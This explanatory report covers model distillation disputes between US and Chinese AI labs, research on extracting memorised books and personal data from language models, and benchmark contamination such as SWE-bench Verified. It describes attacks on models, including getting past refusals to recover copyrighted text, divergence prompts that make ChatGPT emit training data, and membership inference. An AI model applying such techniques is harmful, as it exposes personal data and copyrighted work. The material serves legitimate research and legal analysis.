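DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how much a smaller model can gain from learning from a stronger one. DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher to train smaller models on about 800,000 examples. One of these students, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Anthropic's 150,000 exchanges, nearly a fifth as many as the examples DeepSeek used for its students, could therefore have been valuable if they were well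 chosen.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for doubt. It describes small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked their output, but tests showed little improvement on tasks the training examples didn't cover, because the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. The experiments predate training on long written reasoning, which seems to transfer more, but they still suggest that a model trained this way improves most in the areas its owner asked about. That fits the narrow focus on coding and tool use in Anthropic's account.

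According to Axios, Kratsios himself argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' view, five months later, that distillation is significantly shortening Chinese development times.

None of this research measures what the accused companies gained. The cleanest test would be to train a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 twice, with and without the American outputs, and only Moonshot could do that. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. That may be right, but DeepSeek had already said in its report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

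### Whether distillation is lawful

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. OpenAI and Anthropic have long forbidden customers to use outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A customer who accepts these terms and then distils Claude has breached them. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a reseller opened the accounts, the laboratory that bought the answers may argue that it never accepted any terms. Even if an American company won its case, it would still have to collect the money in China.

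Calling distillation an "attack" suggests hacking, and United States law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with permission to use a system does not commit this offence merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. An ordinary subscriber who distils a model therefore has a good defence. The defence is weaker for a company that the provider has expressly excluded and that returns under thousands of false names, because it may never have had permission.

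The accusers have little basis for a copyright claim. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that copyright protects human authorship, and cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which an American appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work must have a human author. If nobody owns copyright in Claude's answers, copying them is not infringement. Karim adds that distillation copies "behaviour, not text", and that copyright does not protect ideas or methods of operation. *Thaler* concerned an image that the plaintiff said a machine had made alone, so it doesn't settle what happens when a person contributes to a model's answer. But that person would normally be the customer who wrote the prompt, not the company that runs the model, and the companies' terms have generally given customers any rights that exist in the outputs.

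Karim compares the student model to someone who attends a brilliant professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and builds a condensed course from them. The comparison fits a customer who uses a model openly better than it fits the 2026 accusations, in which the accused had been barred from using the model and allegedly gained access through 24,000 accounts under false identities. The law may treat that way of gaining access as wrongful even if it allows learning from the model's outputs.

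Trade-secret law makes the same distinction. It permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and a distillation campaign run through false accounts involves both. A trade-secret claim is also difficult because answers that any paying customer can read are hard to describe as secret.

*Compulife Software v. Newman* may offer a way round that obstacle. Compulife offered free life-insurance quotes on a public website, and competitors used a program to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many quotes by machine could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation. American laboratories could make the same argument about the mass collection of their models' answers. However, Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, which the program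 partly reconstructed. A language model has no stored collection of answers, and a student model trained on its answers does not contain its weights.

The claim of theft is stronger for hidden reasoning, because the provider takes steps to conceal it from customers and anyone who wants it has to bypass a protection. The July campaign against OpenAI is the event in this dispute closest to the legal idea of stealing a secret, although OpenAI describes it as a violation of its terms of service.

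American politicians may change the law before a court settles these questions. In July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions against Chinese companies found to engage in intellectual property theft, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Members of Congress were considering penalties of their own. To sanction Moonshot or Alibaba under the 2023 law against "significant theft" of trade secrets, the government would have to decide that their distillation was theft of that kind.

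### The charge of inconsistency

On 1 September 2026, a week before the advisory, the US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. It argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, which needs no permission, and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, compares the two documents and concludes that Washington "can't have it both ways", calling it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing but a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on American outputs.

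A lawyer for the laboratories could answer that the two positions concern different laws. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, while the complaint about distillation rests on false accounts and broken contracts. Someone can consistently accept that anyone may learn from a newspaper and still object to people using false names to get a subscription.

That answer supports the complaint about access, but it doesn't justify calling distillation "theft". If a student model's abilities are stolen because they came from Claude's answers, it is hard to see why abilities that came from journalists' articles are not. The publishers arguably have the better claim, because their articles are human-written and copyrighted. The laboratories' critics can also argue from contract, since many websites' terms forbid automated copying. The Decoder added "yes, you read that right" when it reported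 that Google and OpenAI were complaining about data theft.

The laboratories also make an argument that does not depend on ownership. Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, opens with the heading "Why distillation is a safety issue". Anthropic's claim is plausible, because the thousands of programming answers used to train a student model will include few refusals. But the objection would apply equally to a model that a company had trained from scratch without safeguards, which nobody would call stolen.

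### What each description leads people to do

People who see distillation as an attack try to identify who is doing it. Anthropic has built software to recognise coordinated accounts and prompts that ask for reasoning, shares its findings with other companies, and checks the identity of people who apply through its programmes for education, security research and startups. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. These checks suit the problem well because the pattern across thousands of accounts reveals a campaign even when a single prompt looks harmless. The burden falls mostly on honest students and small companies, who have to prove who they are.

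A company that considers its models' reasoning a secret will hide it more thoroughly. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. OpenAI now scans what its models send to outside tools for traces of reasoning. In its internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

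That is a large improvement in hiding the exact text, but competitors may not need it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. OpenAI also trained its student models with reinforcement learning, but only lightly, so the two results may differ because a competitor who trains for longer can make up for poorer examples.

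O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all. Customers pay for reasoning tokens and use them to supervise AI systems that work on their own. Customers often first notice that a system is going wrong by reading its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning from competitors also hides early warnings from the customers who could stop the system.

The agencies' most unusual advice is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that providers would do this without telling the user. Hsiao also describes the advisory as treating a model's outputs as "an exfiltration surface". That phrase fits MITRE's broad sense of "exfiltration"; Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, cite an ATLAS entry called "Exfiltration via ML Inference API". The phrase is odd in the narrower sense, because the provider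 itself sends every answer.

Altering answers would make distillation less useful, but some honest customers would receive altered answers too. Suppose a provider has ten million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The provider would give worse answers to 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones, and the honest customers would not know why their code had stopped working. A provider could act only when it was nearly certain, as the agencies seem to intend, but it would then catch fewer distillers. The agencies also say that distillers already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures. In the usual terms of AI security, a provider that alters answers so that a rival's model learns badly is poisoning the rival's training data.

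Anthropic also argues that distillation lets Chinese laboratories get around American export controls on advanced chips, and that the controls are still worthwhile because large-scale distillation itself requires such chips. Both claims can be true, since a student model still has to be trained even when another model generates its training data. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supported the controls before it made the accusation, so its estimate of how much they gained from Claude should be checked independently.

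Anyone who regards distillation as lawful learning will think none of this is necessary, beyond closing accounts that break the rules. On that view, a laboratory protects its lead by releasing better models and accepts that competitors will learn from whatever it sells. The White House's plan to share intelligence with American companies also failed to satisfy some who wanted firmer action. Lawfare called the April memo "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry China's laboratories. According to Anthropic, the largest campaign it had ever detected, which it attributed to Alibaba, was already under way when the memo came out and continued for six more weeks.

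## Training text recovered from language models

The publishers suing OpenAI object to its training on their articles. Authors and publishers also complain in such lawsuits that a trained model can reproduce their text. Researchers have tested this by trying to extract training data from models, and have recovered email signatures, whole poems and, since 2025, nearly complete novels.

### Books recovered from open models

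Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that Meta and others had used for training. They picked half the books at random. The rest included popular novels, obscure titles and works by writers who were suing Meta.

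The test takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50, and calculates the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. It repeats this every ten characters to the end of the book, which produces about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if a model gave every correct token a 90% chance, it would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about 87% per token. Because they had the model's weights, they could calculate these figures without generating any text.

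A book's coverage is the share of its text, measured in characters, that falls within at least one extracted continuation. The table shows coverage at three stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
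|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Harry Potter rises to 96.3%. But the model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and most of the 14 models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. An average would have hidden how much of Harry Potter the model memorised, which is the result that matters most to the book's author.

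Coverage tests supply the true preceding text every time, so the tester must already have the book, and high coverage doesn't show that a reader without it could get it out of the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with Harry Potter. They started Llama 3.1 70B with only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter number each time. The result was a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case.

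### Books recovered from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and can filter its output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these safeguards work by trying to recover thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, from four commercial models in August and September 2025.

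The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text word for word. If that worked, they kept asking for more without supplying more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known technique for getting past refusals.

Since no model returned a perfect copy, the team needed a rule for what to count. They matched stretches of the output to the book in order, joined stretches separated by only a few words, and discarded any that were still shorter than 100 words. Dividing the remaining matched words by the length of the book gives what they call near-verbatim recall. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

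| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest stretch | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also returned at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok was about 3,700 words.

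Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they adjusted the settings for each one. GPT-4.1's low score also reflects its refusals more than how much it memorized. It refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but the team recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

The 95.8% from Claude and the 96.3% from Llama measure different things. Llama's figure counts short passages, each prompted with the real text before it and each with perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing. Claude's figure counts text the model actually produced, in order, after the team had supplied little more than a sentence, so only Claude's result resembles what a reader would call recovering the book.

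Both teams also tested books that could not have been in the models' training data. Ahmed and colleagues failed to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. Cooper and colleagues could extract only copyright notices and popular quotations from books published in 2025.

### Earlier extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-2 had memorised passages of its training data. Many researchers had assumed that a large model would memorise very little, because it is trained on most of its text only a few times. The team generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that more than 600 were word for word in the training data. One contained a person's name, postal address,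 email address, phone number and fax number.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" describes its method as an attack but notes that a model can produce memorised text without an attacker. For example, it reports at least one memorised passage among the 1,000 samples that OpenAI published to demonstrate GPT-3.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested ChatGPT, which at first seemed to reveal almost no training data. They then found a type of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce raw text, some of it memorised. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They identified these by searching nine terabytes of public web data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information,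 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to recite its training text, which made the model appear to have memorized none of it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of a book.

### What each word refers to

In this literature, "extraction" means recovering training text rather than a model's parameters. Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with it.

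| Term | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | The model has retained particular training text closely enough to reproduce it |
| Discoverable memorisation | The model gives the right continuation when prompted with the true text before it |
| Extractable memorisation | Someone without the training data can find a prompt that produces the text |
| Regurgitation | The model outputs memorised text, whether or not anyone wanted it |
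| Extraction | Someone recovers training text from the model's output |
| Reconstruction | Someone rebuilds training data, exactly or approximately |
| Membership inference | Someone works out whether a particular item was in the training data |

Nasr and colleagues distinguish discoverable from extractable memorisation by whether the tester has the training text. A publisher can test for discoverable memorisation of a novel it owns, while a stranger looking for phone numbers can test only for extractable memorisation. The researchers treat the discoverable amount as an upper limit, since an attacker should do no better than someone who already has the text. ChatGPT was an exception. When the researchers prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had already recovered from it, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A publisher who relied on that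 test would have concluded that the model had memorised very little.

Reconstruction is a broader term than extraction because it includes approximate results. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an attacker who recovers a blurred likeness of someone a face-recognition model can recognise. They reserve "extraction" for exact text, which they consider more dangerous because an approximate password is useless. The later book experiments relaxed this requirement because a few wrong words do not stop the output from being a copy of the novel.

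Researchers don't fully agree on what memorisation means either. Cooper and colleagues say a model has memorised a training text if someone could reconstruct the text by examining the model in any way. Ahmed and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, only require that someone could tell from the model whether it was trained on the text. By that definition, a model may have memorised a text even if nobody could recover any of it.

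### How membership inference works

Suppose an insurer trains a model on letters from customers who claimed for cancer treatment. An outsider has a paragraph in which a woman gives her name, street and job but doesn't mention cancer. The outsider wants to know whether the paragraph came from one of those letters.

Training makes the text a model has seen more probable, so the outsider measures how probable the model finds the paragraph. A high figure alone proves little, because some text is easy to predict anyway. The outsider therefore compares it with the figure from a similar model that never saw the letters:

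| Text | Average probability per token, insurer's model | Same, comparison model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's paragraph | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| A standard polite greeting | 70% | 65% | 1.1 |

The greeting looks more familiar than the paragraph when only the insurer's model is used. The ratio corrects this, and an outsider who had set the cut-off at 2 would conclude that the paragraph was in the training data. A lower cut-off would catch more of the real letters but also wrongly flag more text that was not in the training data.

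The attack reveals that this woman's letter was in the training data, which here means she claimed for cancer treatment. It recovers no text, since the outsider already had the paragraph. The harm from membership inference depends on what being in the training data implies about a person. If the data were the public web, the same answer would usually reveal nothing of interest.

Membership inference is also a step in extraction. A model that produces a phone number may have invented it, and an attacker who can't tell has gained little. Carlini and colleagues ranked GPT-2's outputs by comparing the probability GPT-2 gave each text with the probabilities other models gave it, and with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. With their best combination of methods, 67% of the samples they selected were real training text. Nasr and colleagues say that recovering training text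 is only a measurement, not an attack, unless there is a reliable way to tell memorised text from invented text.

### How many attempts to allow

The usual test for discoverable memorisation prompts the model once, takes the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the output matches the training text. This method always gives the same output for the same prompt. Commercial systems generally pick at random among likely tokens, so a prompt that fails to recover the text on one attempt can succeed on the next.

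*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single attempt can miss training text that a model is able to reproduce. For one passage, the model's first choice matched the training text for 36 tokens. It then ranked the correct token second, so its output diverged from the text and did not return to it, and the usual test recorded a failure. If each token had been sampled according to the model's probabilities, the model would have produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

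They propose counting attempts instead. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.01, 68 attempts give a chance of 49.5%, and the 69th takes it just past one half. Reaching 95% takes 299 attempts. The table gives the chance of seeing a text at least once:

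| Chance per attempt (q) | 1 attempt | 69 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 16.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50.0% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.7% | 63.2% |

Suppose a tester counts a text as extracted when the chance that the model outputs it at least once is 50% or more. With one attempt, none of the three texts counts. With 69 attempts, the first two count, and with 1,000, all three do, although the model has not changed.

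Hayes and colleagues leave the choice of n open because the right value depends on the information being sought. Someone after a credit card number can tolerate many wrong answers, since there are ways to check which number works, but someone who wants to read a novel can't easily tell which of a thousand versions of a paragraph is the author's. For the developer, n is the number of times anyone uses the prompt. If a million people each try a prompt once and q is 0.1%, about a thousand of them will see the text.

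The prompt matters as much as the number of attempts. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the novel at a time, and nearly 80% when they used 800. Opposing sides in a lawsuit could therefore cite very different but accurate figures for the same book and model.

### Separating memory from good guessing

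A capable model can also complete a text it has never seen, especially a short or formulaic one. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a test therefore needs comparable text from outside the training data. For example, a model asked to repeat a line from *Star Trek* that was probably in its training data will succeed, but it will do just as well with a sentence somebody has just made up, so its success is not evidence of memorization.

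Researchers compared Wikipedia passages that the model OLMo 2 32B had trained on with passages from later articles. The model exactly completed the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had seen and 1.84% of those it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be good guesses. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Requiring a longer match produces fewer hits, but each hit is much stronger evidence that the model memorized the text.

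For single books, the threshold was the highest probability that the model assigned to any passage of a later book by the same author, excluding quotations from older works. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, this threshold was 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1% used in the 2025 study. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel.

Most of that text will never appear. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of "extractable memorisation". The text must pass the threshold set by unseen text and be almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this definition.

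I find the 12.3% figure more reliable than the 68.5% figure because it depends on a limit that anyone can see and dispute. The 68.5% figure depends on a threshold taken from a single comparison book, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold's error rate is unknown.

### Whether a model contains a copy

In copyright law, memorisation matters even if nobody extracts the text, because the model itself might count as a copy. Two European courts ruled on this a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

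GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), it argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced them largely word for word in answer to simple requests. A summary by the law firm CMS uses "memorisation" for text held in the model and "regurgitation" for text it outputs, so GEMA was alleging two separate infringements.

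On 11 November the court agreed with GEMA on both. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproducibly contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction in the legal sense, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court held that the German exception for copying works to analyse text and data does not cover memorisation, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rather than the users who typed the requests.

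OpenAI appealed in early December, according to the law firm MME (2026). *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the music site laut.de, reports that the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the AI music company Suno over six songs. That ruling is not final either.

In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. That left a claim about bringing the model into the country. To win, Getty had to show that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the judge, Joanna Smith, as holding that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one.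 She described them as the product of patterns learnt in training.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. Its underlying claim was that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's argument, what the weights contain may stop mattering in English law, at least for this kind of claim.

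Researchers have described the same technical facts in ways that support either court. Cooper and colleagues say that text a model can reproduce must be encoded in its weights, since it has no other source. Hayes and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to generate very close copies when prompted, and add that models "do not 'contain' bitwise or code-wise copies" of their training data. A. Feder Cooper co-wrote both papers, and the statements are compatible, because a file can hold a copy of a document without containing readable text, as a compressed file does. But a compressed file returns its document every time, while a model returns a passage with some probability and only for certain prompts. A court has to decide how low that probability can be for the model still to count as holding a copy.

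The book experiments suggest that whether a model contains copies depends on the book. Llama 3.1 70B contains Harry Potter for practical purposes, but almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that these claims are poorly suited to class actions, because each author would need evidence about each book. They also point out that if a model is a copy, every download of its published weights could be an infringing distribution, and a court could order the model destroyed.

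### Who the attacker is

Privacy researchers and copyright lawyers often cite the same experiments, but with different threat models.

| | Privacy | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | The person the text is about | The author or publisher |
| The user | The attacker | A customer, a pirate or the author's own lawyer |
| The developer | The defender | The accused |
| Text of most concern | Rare and personal | Original work, often popular |
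| Memorised text that never comes out | A risk | Possibly an infringement already |

When extraction is treated as a privacy problem, the developer and the person whose data was used in training both want to stop the user from recovering it. Carlini and colleagues considered memorisation worst when the text came from very few documents, and measured this with k, the largest number of training documents in which the text may appear. A phone number found on only one web page has k = 1. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) follows this approach by using only passages that occur once in the training data. Such a measure gives little weight to Harry Potter, which people quote constantly online, even though repetition is one of the main reasons that models memorise a text.

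Reproducing personal text can cause harm even when the text is already public. GPT-2 output contact details that their owner had posted online for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still regard this as a privacy violation, because the person had shared the details for one purpose and the model could output them to anyone for another.

In a copyright dispute, calling the user an attacker helps the developer. If recovering a page takes thousands of prompts or a trick to get past refusals, the developer can argue that the user did the copying. Cooper and colleagues accept that such a user should probably bear some responsibility, and note that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". The argument is weaker when a plain request works, as it did with Gemini and Grok. The Munich court rejected it for lyrics that ChatGPT produced from simple prompts.

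The two threat models also require different defences. A query limit reduces n for a single attacker, and an output filter can stop a phone number or a lyric from reaching the user, but neither changes the weights. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics both in its answers and in the model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. A perfect filter would satisfy only the first part of that order. To comply with the second, OpenAI would presumably have to remove the lyrics from the model or keep the model off servers in Germany.

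## Leakage without an attacker: test data that reaches training

Memorisation causes a different problem when a model memorises the test a developer uses to measure it. Machine-learning practitioners call this "data leakage". They use the phrase whenever information from the test data gets into training, or a model learns from information it won't have when people use it. Data leakage makes the model's score false, even if nobody has taken anything and no secret has got out.

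Suppose the insurer has 10,000 old claims, each marked honest or fraudulent. It trains a fraud detector on 8,000 and keeps 2,000 for testing. The test score should predict how well the detector will do on next month's claims. If 500 of the test claims are also among the 8,000, the detector can memorize their labels, and the score will be too high. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from".

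### Eight ways to get a false score

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts these errors into eight types. The table applies each type to the insurer.

| Type | What the insurer does wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Scores the detector on the claims it learned from |
| Joint pre-processing | Fills gaps in the training claims with averages that include the test claims |
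| Joint feature selection | Uses all 10,000 claims to choose which details predict fraud, then splits them |
| Duplicates | Has the same claim in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Includes a "referred to police" column, which staff fill in only after they suspect fraud |
| Temporal leakage | Trains on claims from 2025 and tests on claims from 2023 |
| Non-independence | Puts one customer's claims in both sets, then reports how well the detector judges new customers |
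| Sampling bias | Leaves the borderline claims out of the test |

In the last case, sampling bias, no information passes from the test data to the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier writers did not count sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it also produces a misleading correlation and an inflated score. "Leakage" therefore now covers several kinds of error, including some in which no data moves.

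Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had checked their own fields for such errors. In 2023 they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their latest count, on Princeton University's project page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. Nearly a quarter of those papers come from one review of research on law, which found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it covered. The total is a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. It doesn't give an error rate for science as a whole, since the papers aren't a representative sample.

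### The civil-war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan then looked closely at civil war prediction. Political scientists had begun to use complex models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and some reported that these did far better than logistic regression. Of the 12 papers with complete code and data, four made that claim, and Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in only those four.

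One of them was by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016). More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. They used a program to fill the gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan traced what went wrong in an appendix to their 2022 preprint, also called *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*:

1. The program processed the training and test data together.
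2. It treated the outcome, war or peace, as one more clue to the missing values.
3. It therefore gave countries at war and countries at peace different values for variables such as agricultural exports, including in the test data.
4. The random forest learned to recognise those artificial values, and so recovered the answers that the program had used to make them.

Logistic regression gained less from the error because it can learn that war becomes more likely as a variable rises or falls, but it can't learn that a narrow range of middle values indicates peace. In a simulation of the same mistake, Kapoor and Narayanan found that the random forest scored higher the more data they deleted beforehand.

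They corrected the error by filling the gaps using patterns from the training data alone. Each score below is an AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen case of war as riskier than a randomly chosen case of peace. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Model | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Muchlinski and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
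| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The random forest fell from first place to second. In another of the four papers, the complex model's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, and in the other two it disappeared. The corrected figures remove the evidence that the complex models were better. They are still a poor measure of how predictable civil wars are, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, because a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor one however carefully the gaps are filled.

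Kapoor and Narayanan don't regard leakage of this kind as a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan says he has made several of these mistakes in his own work.

### Benchmark contamination and SWE-bench Verified

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Many benchmarks are public, and developers train the models on much of the public web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes by which test tasks reach training data. A crawler may copy the benchmark's files or a blog post that discusses the answers. Somebody may build a training set out of similar questions. A developer may also include the test deliberately to get a higher score, which is the only one of these routes for which someone is to blame.

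SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of models' programming ability. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a real bug and the code from before a programmer fixed it. The model must write its own fix, which has to pass tests it can't see. The programmer's fix, known as the gold patch, is usually on the public web.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a particular function name that the task description didn't mention. A model that hadn't seen the answers and failed all 82 tasks could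 score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced some gold patches or task descriptions in exact detail. Claude, for example, quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Privacy researchers call this technique an extraction attack, but OpenAI used it to check a benchmark for contamination. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI also checked that it "didn't leak too much information" to the model it was questioning, which is a different sense of "leak" from test data reaching training.

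The two faults make each other worse. One task could be passed only by adding an option called "edit_only", which the description did not require. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the software had gained such an option around that version. On a task like this, a model that has seen the answer passes where an equally good programmer who hasn't seen it would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points of its score.

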